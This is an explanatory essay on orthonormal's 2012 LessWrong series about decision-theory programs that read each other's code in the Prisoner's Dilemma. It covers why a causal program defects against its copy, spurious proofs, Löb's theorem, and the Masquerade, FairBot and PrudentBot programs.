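# Why orthonormal's causal decision theory program defects against its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma

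## The task: a program that plays against another program it can read

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. A program that follows this theory defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy of itself. Each copy then receives a payoff of 1, though each would have received 2 if both had cooperated.

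The program comes from a series of posts that a writer using the name orthonormal published in 2012 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. The first post, *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* (2012), published on 13 March, treats a decision theory as an algorithm that takes in an agent's knowledge and goals and returns an action. It also describes informally where causal decision theory seems to go wrong. The technical posts begin with *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I* (2012), published on 24 March, which sets up a tournament between programs and shows how the most obvious entry fails. Part II, published on 6 April, fixes that failure by substituting a fixed value for a program's output, and uses this method to build the causal program. Part III, published on 14 April, attempts a program for Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which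 is supposed to cooperate with its copy.

### The game and the theory

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The usual story makes them arrested bank robbers. In the version in Arbital's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an entry in an online reference work, each faces one year in prison, and a player who testifies takes a year off their own sentence and adds two years to the other's. The players care about nothing except their own time in prison. If the payoff is three minus the years served, the game looks like this, with the row player's payoff first:

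| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does (3 instead of 2 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects). A player can see this from their own payoffs alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, without considering how the opponent reasons.

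A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Mutual defection is an equilibrium in this game, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, because a player who switches alone from mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 3, and when only one player cooperates, that player gains by defecting instead. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2 instead of 1.

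Causal decision theory recommends defecting because defecting has the higher expected value. The theory weights each outcome by a probability that reflects what the act would cause, and ignores what the act is merely evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats this distinction as central to the theory. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. The players are isolated, so neither cooperating nor defecting can change p. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, which is 1 more at every value of p. The Primer expresses the same idea as an assumption of independence, meaning that the agent could decide either way without changing anyone else's simultaneous decision.

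Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, further challenges that assumption. In the Primer's version, an alien named Omega, which predicts choices accurately, presents a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box; otherwise the box is empty. A causal decision theorist reasons that the prediction has already been made, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. The causal decision theorist therefore takes both and gets $1,000, while someone who takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000. The Primer argues that this is a fair test because the payoff depends only on which action Omega predicts, not on the reasoning behind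 it.

### The tournament

Real decisions involve complications, such as unreliable memory and perception, that have little to do with the core of decision theory. Part I avoids them by using an artificial contest. A programmer submits a program, X, which plays a series of one-on-one games, each against some other program, Y. The game, G, is code that computes the payoffs from the two programs' outputs. X receives the code of G, the code of Y, and a number indicating which player it is; Y receives the matching inputs. X can also access its own code through quining, a technique for writing a program that contains its own text. The program holds a template and a rule for filling in the template with itself, which together let it reconstruct its full code. It cannot include a full copy of itself directly, because that copy would need another inside it.

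Programs keep no memory between games and cannot rewrite themselves, so they cannot cooperate in one game to earn cooperation in the next, as players can in repeated games. Payoffs depend only on the two programs' outputs, with no extra credit for good reasoning. Each program may randomise using its own source of random numbers. Some entrants are included to test how the others react. One might always cooperate, and another might act as Newcomb's predictor.

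The field may also include exact copies of X. The programmer collects none of the copies' winnings, and X cannot tell whether it is the original. The programmer wants X's own payoff in the table above to be large and has no stake in the copy's, so any case for cooperating with a copy must rest on something other than their combined winnings.

Mathematicians now study this setting as open-source game theory, which Levine (2026) traces in *Math for AI safety* to work by Howard and Tennenholtz. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analysed the case that interested orthonormal, one-shot play between algorithms that can read each other's source code.

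One reader of Part I objected that access to source code turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game with no correct entry. Any program D could face a field of opponents that defect against D and cooperate with everyone else, and D would then do worse than any rival. In reply, orthonormal granted that the game differs from the classical one and compared it to the Cold War, in which each power had spies inside the other's government. orthonormal also answered that a program trying to maximise its own stated payoffs would not single out D in this way. This answer seems fair, but it means that a program can be called "better" only against opponents that pursue their own payoffs or follow some simple fixed rule.

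To use its opponent's code, X must be able to draw conclusions from it. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to throw each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. If Y's code shows that Y always throws Rock, X can do much better by throwing Paper. X works this out with an inference module, which takes a statement about the programs or the game and returns true, false or unknown. It never returns a wrong answer. An automated theorem prover that gives up after a set time could serve as this module.

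The module must sometimes answer "unknown", because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem both imply that no module can correctly deduce the output of every program. It may fail even in an ordinary game where X tries to deduce Y's output while Y tries to deduce X's. In such cases, Part I has X play a Nash equilibrium as a fallback.

### The naive program and its spurious proofs

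The natural way to use an inference module is what Part I calls naive decision theory. For each possible output A, X tries to prove that "if X outputs A, then the payoff is B" for some B. If it succeeds for every A, it outputs the A with the highest B. Otherwise, it plays a Nash equilibrium. Every statement it relies on is true, and its worst case appears to be an equilibrium payoff.

The problem comes from how formal logic treats "if". The statement "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. X produces only one output, so for every other output the "if" clause is false, and the statement is true with any payoff in the "then" clause.

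Part I illustrates this with a one-player game in which output a pays $1 and output b pays $10. X ought to prove that a yields $1 and that b yields $10, and then output b. But the following run is just as consistent:

1. X proves that it outputs a.
2. X proves "if X outputs a, then the payoff is $1".
3. X proves "if X outputs b, then the payoff is $0".
4. X compares $1 with $0 and outputs a.

The statement about b is logically true because X does not output b, though it looks false because b pays $10. X does not output b because it has proved the statement. This is a spurious counterfactual. X can prove one only about an act it does not take, so its actual payoff never reveals the error.

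Such a circle is consistent, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) works through a case in which it must occur. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it gets whichever it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if it takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y", where x and y may be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

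Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it given enough time, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true because the agent gets $5, and the second half would be true because the agent does not take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true, and the formal system can prove this. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, says that if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. P therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Giving the agent more time doesn't help, because a long enough search is certain to find this proof.

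Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly by having their agent take the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof. An agent that treats the two bills alike and looks for short proofs first will also take the $10 here, because the genuine proofs are very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post by another LessWrong writer, cousin_it (2012), suggests that this approach is not very reliable. Adding a long computation to the branch of the world program that pays 10 lengthens the genuine proof but leaves the spurious one about as short as before, since the spurious proof can ignore that branch. cousin_it also proved that a searcher which supplies only valid proofs can lead an agent to choose 5 over 10. In a tournament with published source code, this is also a security problem, because an opponent's programmer might try to plant such proofs.

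Part I considers some quick repairs. Forbidding X to deduce its own output does not work, since X can deduce the same fact in a coded form that no rule will always recognise. A more promising repair has X prove statements of the form "if X outputs A, then Y outputs B" and look up the payoffs afterwards. Identical programs in a symmetric game give identical outputs, so against a copy X can prove that if it cooperates Y cooperates, and that if it defects Y defects. It then compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. But if X in fact defects, "if X cooperates, then Y defects" is also true, and an X that proves this first compares 0 with 1 and defects. Both runs are self-consistent, and the order in which the module searches for proofs determines which one happens. This dependence on search order makes the repair unsatisfactory, even though one of the two runs ends in cooperation.

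The comments under Part I contain a blunter remedy, which one reader credited to Vladimir Nesov. If X ever proves that it will not output A, it must output A at once. A module that proves only true statements can then never prove that X will not output A. Another reader found the rule weird and asked whether a president who proves that he will not push the nuclear button should therefore push it.

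The difficulty remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. If it is certain it will not do A, it gives A probability zero, and the probability of any result conditional on A is zero divided by zero. If it is slightly uncertain, the conditional probability is defined but can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to go badly because in every case where it turns right, the damage has also made it insane.

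### Five criteria for a better theory

The Primer had already set out what a replacement for causal decision theory should achieve:

1. One can formalise it at least as well as causal decision theory.
2. Its answers are at least as good as those of causal decision theory. In particular, it is always right in one-player games, and in two-player zero-sum games it finds or beats a Nash equilibrium when the other player is willing and able to do the same.
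3. It does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It reaches mutual cooperation with some agents where causal decision theory reaches mutual defection, it does not cooperate with a partner that defects, and (arguably) it defects against a partner that would cooperate regardless.
4. It takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.
5. It is reasonably simple and does without a collection of ad hoc rules.

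Naive decision theory can fail even without an opponent, as the $1 and $10 game shows. The requirements about the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are more contentious, because they presuppose that causal decision theory gets those cases wrong. The theory's defenders reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory. The ban on ad hoc rules is probably the most demanding requirement, since without it a programmer could add an exception to the causal program for each awkward case.

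## Writing the program by substitution and running it against its copy

In Part II, orthonormal avoids spurious counterfactuals with a method called substitution. X replaces a program's output with a fixed value, so that what X deduces does not depend on what X actually does.

### The program

The causal program works as follows:

1. For each pair of moves, X puts one move in place of its own output and the other in place of Y's output, and computes the payoffs. This gives it the payoff matrix.
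2. X tries to deduce what Y will output, given that Y receives X's real code.
3. If the deduction succeeds, X outputs the move that pays it most against Y's output. If it fails, X plays its part in a default Nash equilibrium.

Step 1 solves the $1 and $10 game that can defeat naive decision theory. Substituting b into the game's code gives 10 by arithmetic. The result has no "if" clause that X's actual output could make false, so X would still calculate 10 for b even if it had already proved that it would output a. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, X makes four substitutions to calculate the payoffs in the four cells of the table. Even the fallback requires these payoffs, since X cannot find an equilibrium without them.

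Step 2 avoids spurious counterfactuals, although it looks riskier because Y can read X's code and may base its move on a prediction of X. X looks for an unconditional conclusion, such as "Y defects", and the inference module never returns a wrong answer, so if X deduces that Y defects, Y will defect. X then looks up its payoffs against that move in the matrix from step 1. It can compare them without using any claim about what would follow if it made a particular choice.

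Step 3 lets X depart from its default equilibrium when it can predict Y, either to exploit a foolish opponent or to settle on a different equilibrium with a sensible one. If Y randomises and X deduces the odds, X can calculate the expected payoff of each move.

### The run against a copy

Part II contains no trace of the program playing its copy. orthonormal notes only that the program always picks a dominant strategy if there is one, and that defecting is "clearly a bad idea" when Y's source code is identical to X's. The missing steps follow from the program's definition. Step 1 gives the usual payoff table, and X then defects whatever step 2 returns:

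| Result of step 2 | X's payoffs in step 3 | X's output |
|---|---|---|
| The copy defects | 0 for cooperating, 1 for defecting | Defect |
| Unknown | No comparison; mutual defection is the only equilibrium | Defect |
| The copy cooperates | 2 for cooperating, 3 for defecting | Defect |

X can never deduce that the copy cooperates. If it did, it would defect. The copy runs the same code in a symmetric game, so it would defect too, and the deduction would be false. X therefore either deduces that the copy defects or deduces nothing. Both programs defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

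Whether X deduces anything depends on its inference module. A module that runs Y's code gets stuck, because the copy starts running X's code, which starts running the copy's, and so on until time runs out. A module that can reason about code without running it may avoid this loop. It only has to establish that the copy defects whatever the copy's step 2 returns, as the table shows. Part I of *Decision Theories* describes a standard way to defeat an inference module: run it on a modified version of itself for which any correct answer would produce a contradiction. The copy creates no such contradiction, because it makes the same move for every answer.

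More deductive power would not get the two programs to cooperate. If each copy deduces the other's move, each plays a best reply to the move the other makes, and two moves that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium by definition. If neither copy deduces anything, both fall back on a Nash equilibrium. In both cases they fail to cooperate, because mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

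### What X holds fixed

X correctly deduces that the copy defects. If there is an error, it is in the next step, where X compares a payoff of 0 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. X would get 0 only if it cooperated while the copy defected, which cannot happen because their outputs always match. The only possible results are 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. X rejects cooperation because it varies its own move while holding the copy's fixed.

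orthonormal describes this feature openly: "X acts as if its own eventual output cannot cause Y's output". That is the reason for calling the program an instance of causal decision theory. X does take into account that Y may be trying to predict it, but it treats Y as though Y were predicting some unrelated program.

Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* presents a rival view, on which an agent should see itself as deciding what its reasoning process outputs wherever that process runs. On this view, a causal decision theorist is like a calculator on Mars that imagines it could answer 5 to 2 + 2 while all the other calculators still answer 4. The analogy describes X's comparison well, but it doesn't settle whether the comparison is a mistake, since X's move does not cause the copy's.

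Another LessWrong post, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, reaches the same result with a differently built agent. The agent can have a Simulator, which runs a function for a limited number of steps, and a Correlator, which looks for proofs that two functions give the same output because their source code is similar. The causal agent has only the Simulator. It can never finish simulating its copy, however much time it has, so it assigns probabilities to the copy's possible outputs. Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever those probabilities are, so the agent defects. An agent that also has a Correlator can prove that the copy's output equals its own, so it chooses between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

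orthonormal's program may be able to prove this equality too. If its module can show that both copies defect, it can show that their outputs are equal. But step 3 makes no use of the equality, so knowing it changes nothing.

### The guarantee against exploitation

orthonormal also claims that the program is "un-exploitable" in a precise sense. Write U for X's payoff and V for Y's, and let (x, y) be the Nash equilibrium with the lowest payoff for X. Then, when X plays Y, at least one of these holds:

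- X's payoff is at least U(x, y).
- Y's payoff is at most V(x, y).

An opponent thus cannot push X below its worst equilibrium payoff and also profit from doing so.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives X exactly its equilibrium payoff of 1, so it satisfies the guarantee. Mutual cooperation would also satisfy it, since X would get 2. The guarantee fails only if X cooperates while Y defects, which gives X 0 and Y 3. It protects X from being exploited but gives no reason to prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

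As a claim about all games, the guarantee is too strong. Here is a game in which it fails, with X choosing the row and X's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

Y does better with Left whatever X does, so the only equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives each player 2. If Y's programmer instead submits a program that always plays Right, X deduces this and plays Bottom, which gives it 1 rather than the 0 it would get from Top. Because X adapts to Y's fixed move, Y gets 3, more than at the equilibrium, and X gets less.

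In a footnote, orthonormal mentions a variant that might resist this kind of pressure. It plays the best reply only if that gives it more than X's default equilibrium would, and otherwise plays its equilibrium move. But, as orthonormal points out, an opponent with a fixed move won't change it in response. In the game above, the variant would play Top against Right and get 0 instead of 1. Against its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the variant still defects, because defecting is both the best reply and the equilibrium move.

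### Newcomb's problem as a game between programs

Part II also turns Newcomb's problem into a game for the tournament. X takes one box or two. Its opponent, a predictor program called P, fills the opaque box only if it can deduce that X takes that box alone. P becomes an ordinary player with its own payoffs if the game rewards it for matching X's decision.

In Part III, orthonormal values the result at 100 for a program that always takes one box and at 1 for a program that always takes both. If the contents of the boxes simply add up, X's payoffs are:

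| | P fills the opaque box | P leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes one box** | 100 | 0 |
| **X takes both boxes** | 101 | 1 |

In each column, X gets 1 more by taking both boxes, so it takes both whatever it deduces about P. A capable P can prove this from X's code, and a weak P will fail to prove that X takes one box. Either way, the opaque box is empty and X gets 1. A trivial program that always takes one box gets 100 from any P that can read its code. orthonormal says that anyone expecting to face P has every incentive to make it easy to deduce that their program takes one box.

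P's code and payoffs differ from X's, but P's move, like the copy's, depends on what X's code outputs, even though no signal passes from X's move to P's. This dependence is enough to produce the loss, and programs can have it without sharing identical code.

### Whether the program is really causal decision theory

orthonormal's program fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of causal decision theory once it has deduced Y's move, because it then treats that move as certain whichever option it is evaluating. The fallback is less orthodox. A causal decision theorist who could not predict Y would normally assign probabilities to Y's moves and maximise expected payoff, as the agent with only a Simulator does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this makes no difference, since both methods lead to defection.

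Vaniver, a commenter under Part III, raised a deeper objection. In this tournament the basic decision is what source code to write. Y reads that code, so changing it can change the outputs of both X and Y, and causal decision theory can count this like any other effect. Vaniver illustrated the point with a table in which the players choose programs instead of moves. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma above, X receives:

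| X's program | Y always cooperates | Y always defects | Y cooperates only with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Cooperates only with its copy** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

This table has two equilibria. In one, both players submit the program that always defects, and each gets 1. In the other, both submit the program that cooperates only with its copy, and each gets 2. The program that cooperates only with its copy never does worse than the one that always defects, and it does better when the other player submits it too, so a causal decision theorist choosing from this table would have good reason to submit it.

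orthonormal was sceptical at first, but then called this a good insight and agreed that a clever causal agent could cooperate by choosing which mathematical object to output, instead of choosing a move. On further review orthonormal withdrew the agreement. An agent that treats its output as separate from the rest of the world will hold Y's behaviour fixed while it compares these objects too, and it will still prefer one that always defects.

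Vaniver asked how such separation could be sensible when the opponent has the agent's source code. "That is what CDT is," orthonormal replied. "'Sensible' doesn't enter into it." On this account, CDT varies the agent's decision while holding everything else fixed, including any copies of the agent's code. It counts the action's effects on someone who sees it but ignores anyone who only predicts it. Vaniver answered that this restriction comes from the physics most causal decision theorists assume, not from the theory itself. A causal decision theorist who believed that perfect prediction sends information back in time would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

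The two seem to have different decision-makers in mind. Vaniver is right about the programmer, who writes the code before the game begins. Y's program reads that code and any copies inherit it, so the programmer's choice causally affects what they do. But a program that cooperates with its copy is not following causal decision theory when it cooperates, because by then its code is fixed and its move has no effect on the copy's. orthonormal's program represents an agent in that position, and it seems a fair rendering of the causal theory.

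### Which function counts as the agent

This leaves the question of how the program picks out "itself". A commenter on *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma whose code calls the agent's function twice, once for each player, and asked whether an agent that defects randomly labels one call "myself" and the other "not myself".

The post's author replied that in this case even a causal agent cooperates. The agent replaces its function's output with a variable, x, in both places, so its payoff is U(x, x), which is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The author argued that a game against a separate copy must represent the second player as a function with a different name but the same source code. The agent then replaces only its own output, so its payoff becomes U(x, y) and it defects.

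Both versions run the same instructions twice and assign payoffs according to the results. They differ only in whether the agent's code appears once under one name or twice under two names. In orthonormal's game the players have separate numbers and step 1 substitutes a separate move for each, so the program always treats its copy as a separate player. A causal decision theorist can defend treating the copy this way, since two machines running the same code are still two machines, and what happens in one need not affect the other. But this choice is made before the substitution, so the substitution cannot justify it. Another commenter under Part III raised a broader form of this objection. orthonormal's framework needs someone to divide the world into the agent, other agents and "dumb matter" before the agent receives its decision problem, and the commenter doubted that the world divides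 so cleanly.

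## Repairing the program so that it cooperates with its copy

### The clique rule

The most direct repair is to keep the causal program but have X cooperate if the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma and Y's source code is identical to X's. The program now gets 2 instead of 1 against its copy and plays as before against every other opponent.

The idea was decades old when orthonormal wrote Part II. In the 1980s, Howard and McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, as Barasz and colleagues recount. Moshe Tennenholtz later analysed a pair of such programs as a program equilibrium, meaning neither programmer would gain by submitting a different program, as in Vaniver's table. Such programs are now called CliqueBots.

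A small difference in code is enough to exclude a program from the clique. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment added to one program's code, which makes the other defect against it. A list of approved partners would help only with those the programmer had thought of in advance, so orthonormal widened the rule to cover opponents whose code is different but equivalent.

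Even the widened rule did not satisfy orthonormal. It meets the Primer's first three criteria, and adding a rule for Newcomb-like games would meet the fourth, but it is still an ad hoc exception, which the fifth excludes. An exception written for one two-player game gives no guidance about games with three players. The rule also misses many chances to cooperate. According to orthonormal, several different programs improve on causal decision theory and cooperate with one another while treating outsiders differently, but the clique program cannot cooperate with any of them.

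### A shortcut that Löb's theorem defeats

A simpler rule would drop the comparison of source code and have X cooperate if it can prove "my output equals Y's output", and defect otherwise. In a footnote to Part II, orthonormal warns that this program may cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, because Löb's theorem supplies the proof that their outputs are equal.

This is the theorem behind the $5 and $10 example: a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Let E be the statement "X's output equals Y's output", where Y always cooperates:

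1. If E has a proof, X finds it, given enough time, and cooperates.
2. Y cooperates too, so the outputs are equal and E is true.
3. The system can check both of these steps from the programs' code, so it can prove "if E has a proof, then E is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, E has a proof. X finds it and cooperates.

X gets 2, but it could have got 3 by defecting, as the causal program would have done. The shortcut therefore makes the program cooperate with copies but loses something the original program did correctly.

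The shortcut handles an opponent that always defects. A proof of E would make X cooperate, which would make E false. A reliable system therefore contains no such proof, and X defects. The two outputs are then equal, but X can't prove that they are.

### Stand-ins for the program's own code

The causal program substitutes moves into the code of the game. The program in Part III of orthonormal's series also replaces its own source code when it predicts Y's move. For each move it could make, it deduces how Y would respond to a trivial program that always makes that move. It then calculates the resulting payoffs and makes the move with the highest one. These deductions concern Y's play against other programs, so they avoid spurious counterfactuals.

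This works well in the formal Newcomb game. The predictor P fills the opaque box for the stand-in that always takes one box and leaves it empty for the stand-in that always takes both. X therefore calculates a payoff of 100 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so it takes one box.

Against its copy, however, X still defects. X has to work out what the copy would do against each stand-in:

- Against the stand-in that always cooperates, the copy calculates 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it defects.
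- Against the stand-in that always defects, the copy calculates 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects.

X calculates that cooperating would earn 0 and defecting 1. The causal program gets the same numbers by holding the copy's move fixed. The new program lets that move depend on the stand-in, but the copy would defect against either stand-in, because neither responds to what the copy does.

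X can also do badly in Newcomb's game. P may be strong enough to predict the trivial stand-ins but too weak to predict X, which is more complicated. X then takes one box because it calculates a payoff of 100, but the box is empty. X gets 0, while the causal program gets 1.

To prevent this, orthonormal adds a sanity check. Before copying the best stand-in, X tries to prove that Y's response to X's real code will give X at least the payoff the stand-in would get. If it can't, it plays a Nash equilibrium. The check also stops an opponent from cooperating with the stand-ins and then defecting against X. But it changes nothing when X plays against its copy, because X has already settled on defecting by the time it runs the check.

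### Stand-ins that respond to the opponent

The next version allows stand-ins that predict Y's move and use a fixed rule to choose their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, match Y's move, or do the opposite. A copy facing the matching stand-in is in much the same position as someone facing Newcomb's predictor. It gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates, and the matching stand-in also gets 2. No other stand-in does better against the copy, so X chooses to match and runs the sanity check.

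Löb's theorem shows that X and its copy both cooperate, although the check looks circular because each must first prove that the other will cooperate. Let A be "X cooperates" and B be "the copy cooperates". If B has a proof, X passes its check and cooperates, so A is true. Likewise, a proof of A makes B true. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so it would make both true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B". Each program therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates, and each gets 2.

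A real program cannot search forever, and if it stops too soon, it may miss a proof that exists. Vladimir Nesov supplied a footnote to Part III with some remedies. One is to find an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof and make the program search at least up to that length.

orthonormal describes each stand-in as a deal of the form "if I deduce that you are doing this, I will do that". X looks for the deal that pays it most among those the opponent would respond to, and the sanity check tests whether the opponent will keep its side. No messages pass between the programs, since each predicts the other.

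This is orthonormal's version of timeless decision theory. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) represents an agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation. As in the view Arbital presents, the agent chooses as if it were settling that output wherever the computation runs, so it cooperates with its copy. orthonormal's program is meant to produce the same behaviour without explicitly containing this principle. It cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the opponent would take one box in Newcomb's problem with the program as the predictor. This matches Yudkowsky's description of when his theory cooperates. According to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, functional decision theory has since replaced the theory.

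The program can do badly in games that offer more than one good deal. It accepts only the best deal that the opponent would accept from any stand-in, so two such programs that favour different deals may fail to agree on anything. In the comments, Vaniver raised the related case of an opponent that cooperates with only 99% probability in return for full cooperation. With the payoffs used here, the opponent would average 2.01 and X would average 1.98, still well above the 1 that X would get from mutual defection. But orthonormal replied that X would defect if the opponent would have cooperated fully with a program that accepted nothing less. Holding out in this way gives opponents a reason to offer full cooperation, but it loses X some deals with opponents that hold out too.

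### The flaw in Part III

Part III now opens with a note that its main result is flawed as written and that orthonormal later found a fix. The follow-up post *Decision Theories, Part 3.5* explains the flaw and renames the program Masquerade, because the program tries on stand-ins like masks.

The Löb argument assumes that each program can prove which stand-in the other will choose. orthonormal shows how this fails with a simpler opponent called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. To cooperate with Masquerade, FairBot must prove that Masquerade will choose a cooperative stand-in. The matching stand-in gets 2 against FairBot, but Masquerade would instead choose any stand-in that got 3 by defecting while FairBot cooperated. An outside observer can see that no stand-in will get 3, because FairBot cooperates only after proving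 that its opponent cooperates, and its proofs are reliable.

FairBot can't prove this about itself, because it would need to prove that its formal system is consistent, meaning that the system never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. As Levine points out, this is a special case of Löb's theorem. If a system proved its own consistency, it would prove that a contradiction P has no proof. It would then prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", since the "if" clause would be false. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove P.

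The stand-in that does the opposite of its opponent is particularly hard for Masquerade to reject. It defects if it can prove that FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it cooperates. When the two have equal powers of proof, orthonormal expects neither to find a proof, so the stand-in cooperates, FairBot defects, and the stand-in gets 0. Masquerade should therefore reject it, but proving this result takes a stronger system than either program has, so Masquerade can't rule out that the stand-in would get 3.

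Giving a program a stronger proof system than its opponent's solves the problem for that program, but a program and its copy have equally strong systems. orthonormal tried a weaker prover for comparing stand-ins and a stronger one for the sanity check. The resulting program cooperated with FairBot but not with itself.

### The repaired program

In *Decision Theories, Part 3.75*, orthonormal repaired the approach with a version of Masquerade that uses only two stand-ins, one that always defects and a modified FairBot. This version omits the troublesome stand-in that does the opposite of its opponent.

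The modified FairBot searches for proofs in a series of increasingly strong systems. It begins with Peano Arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The next system, PA+1, adds the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In each system, FairBot looks first for a proof that its opponent cooperates and then for a proof that its opponent defects. As soon as it finds either proof, it makes the same move as its opponent. Looking for cooperation first ensures that two FairBots cooperate instead of finding a proof that they both defect.

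Consider FairBot against a program that always defects. PA can easily prove that the opponent defects, but it can't rule out that FairBot will first find a false proof that the opponent cooperates. PA+1 can, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. Each result below builds on earlier ones in the same way:

| Result | System that proves it |
|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | PA |
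| FairBot defects against a program that always defects | PA+1 |
| Masquerade defects against a program that always defects | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and FairBot cooperate | PA+3 |
| Masquerade cooperates with its copy | PA+4 |

Against its copy, Masquerade finds that the stand-in that always defects would get 1 and FairBot would get 2, so it chooses FairBot's move and runs the sanity check. PA+4 can prove that the copy reaches the same point, so the Löb argument works and both cooperate. One step of the proof had a gap, which a commenter fixed.

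Masquerade never checks whether its opponent has identical code, so it avoids the clique rule's main weakness. It also avoids the shortcut's mistake when it plays a program that always cooperates. It finds that always defecting would score 3, confirms that the opponent will cooperate with Masquerade too, and defects.

The repair still depends on how far each program searches. According to one comment on Part 3.75, Masquerade as written and a slower version of FairBot would defect against each other. The two could cooperate if the comparison of stand-ins stopped earlier than the other searches.

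### Cooperation without identical code

In a 2014 paper, Barasz and colleagues proved that FairBot cooperates with itself and that no program can exploit it, provided that PA proves only true statements. Their proof of cooperation treats the two FairBots as separate programs, so their code doesn't have to be identical. Versions written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different formal systems.

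FairBot has the same fault as the shortcut in Part II, since it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. The authors argue that one should defect against such a program, using the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so in effect it cooperates whatever the person does. Cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting friends, which nobody would do for the virus's sake.

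They therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- In PA, that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- In PA+1, that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

An opponent that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. PrudentBot cooperates with its copy and with FairBot, and no program can exploit it.

The second test is necessary. Barasz and colleagues considered programs that choose their moves using only what they can prove about how the opponent plays against them. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, because both opponents provably cooperate with it and its tests cannot tell them apart. To distinguish them, a program has to look at how the opponent plays against another program. Masquerade does this too, when it tests how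 the opponent would respond to its stand-ins.

The paper did not find a best program. In the class of programs it studies, any program that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to cooperate with some sufficiently slow variant of FairBot. The authors say their result shows only that such cooperation is possible. It relies on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the computations might be intractably long.

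Their main proofs also place no limit on proof length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches, which shows that two FairBots limited to proofs of length k cooperate once k is large enough. How large k must be is an open problem, according to Levine. With a good explicit bound, a programmer would know how much proof search to allow.

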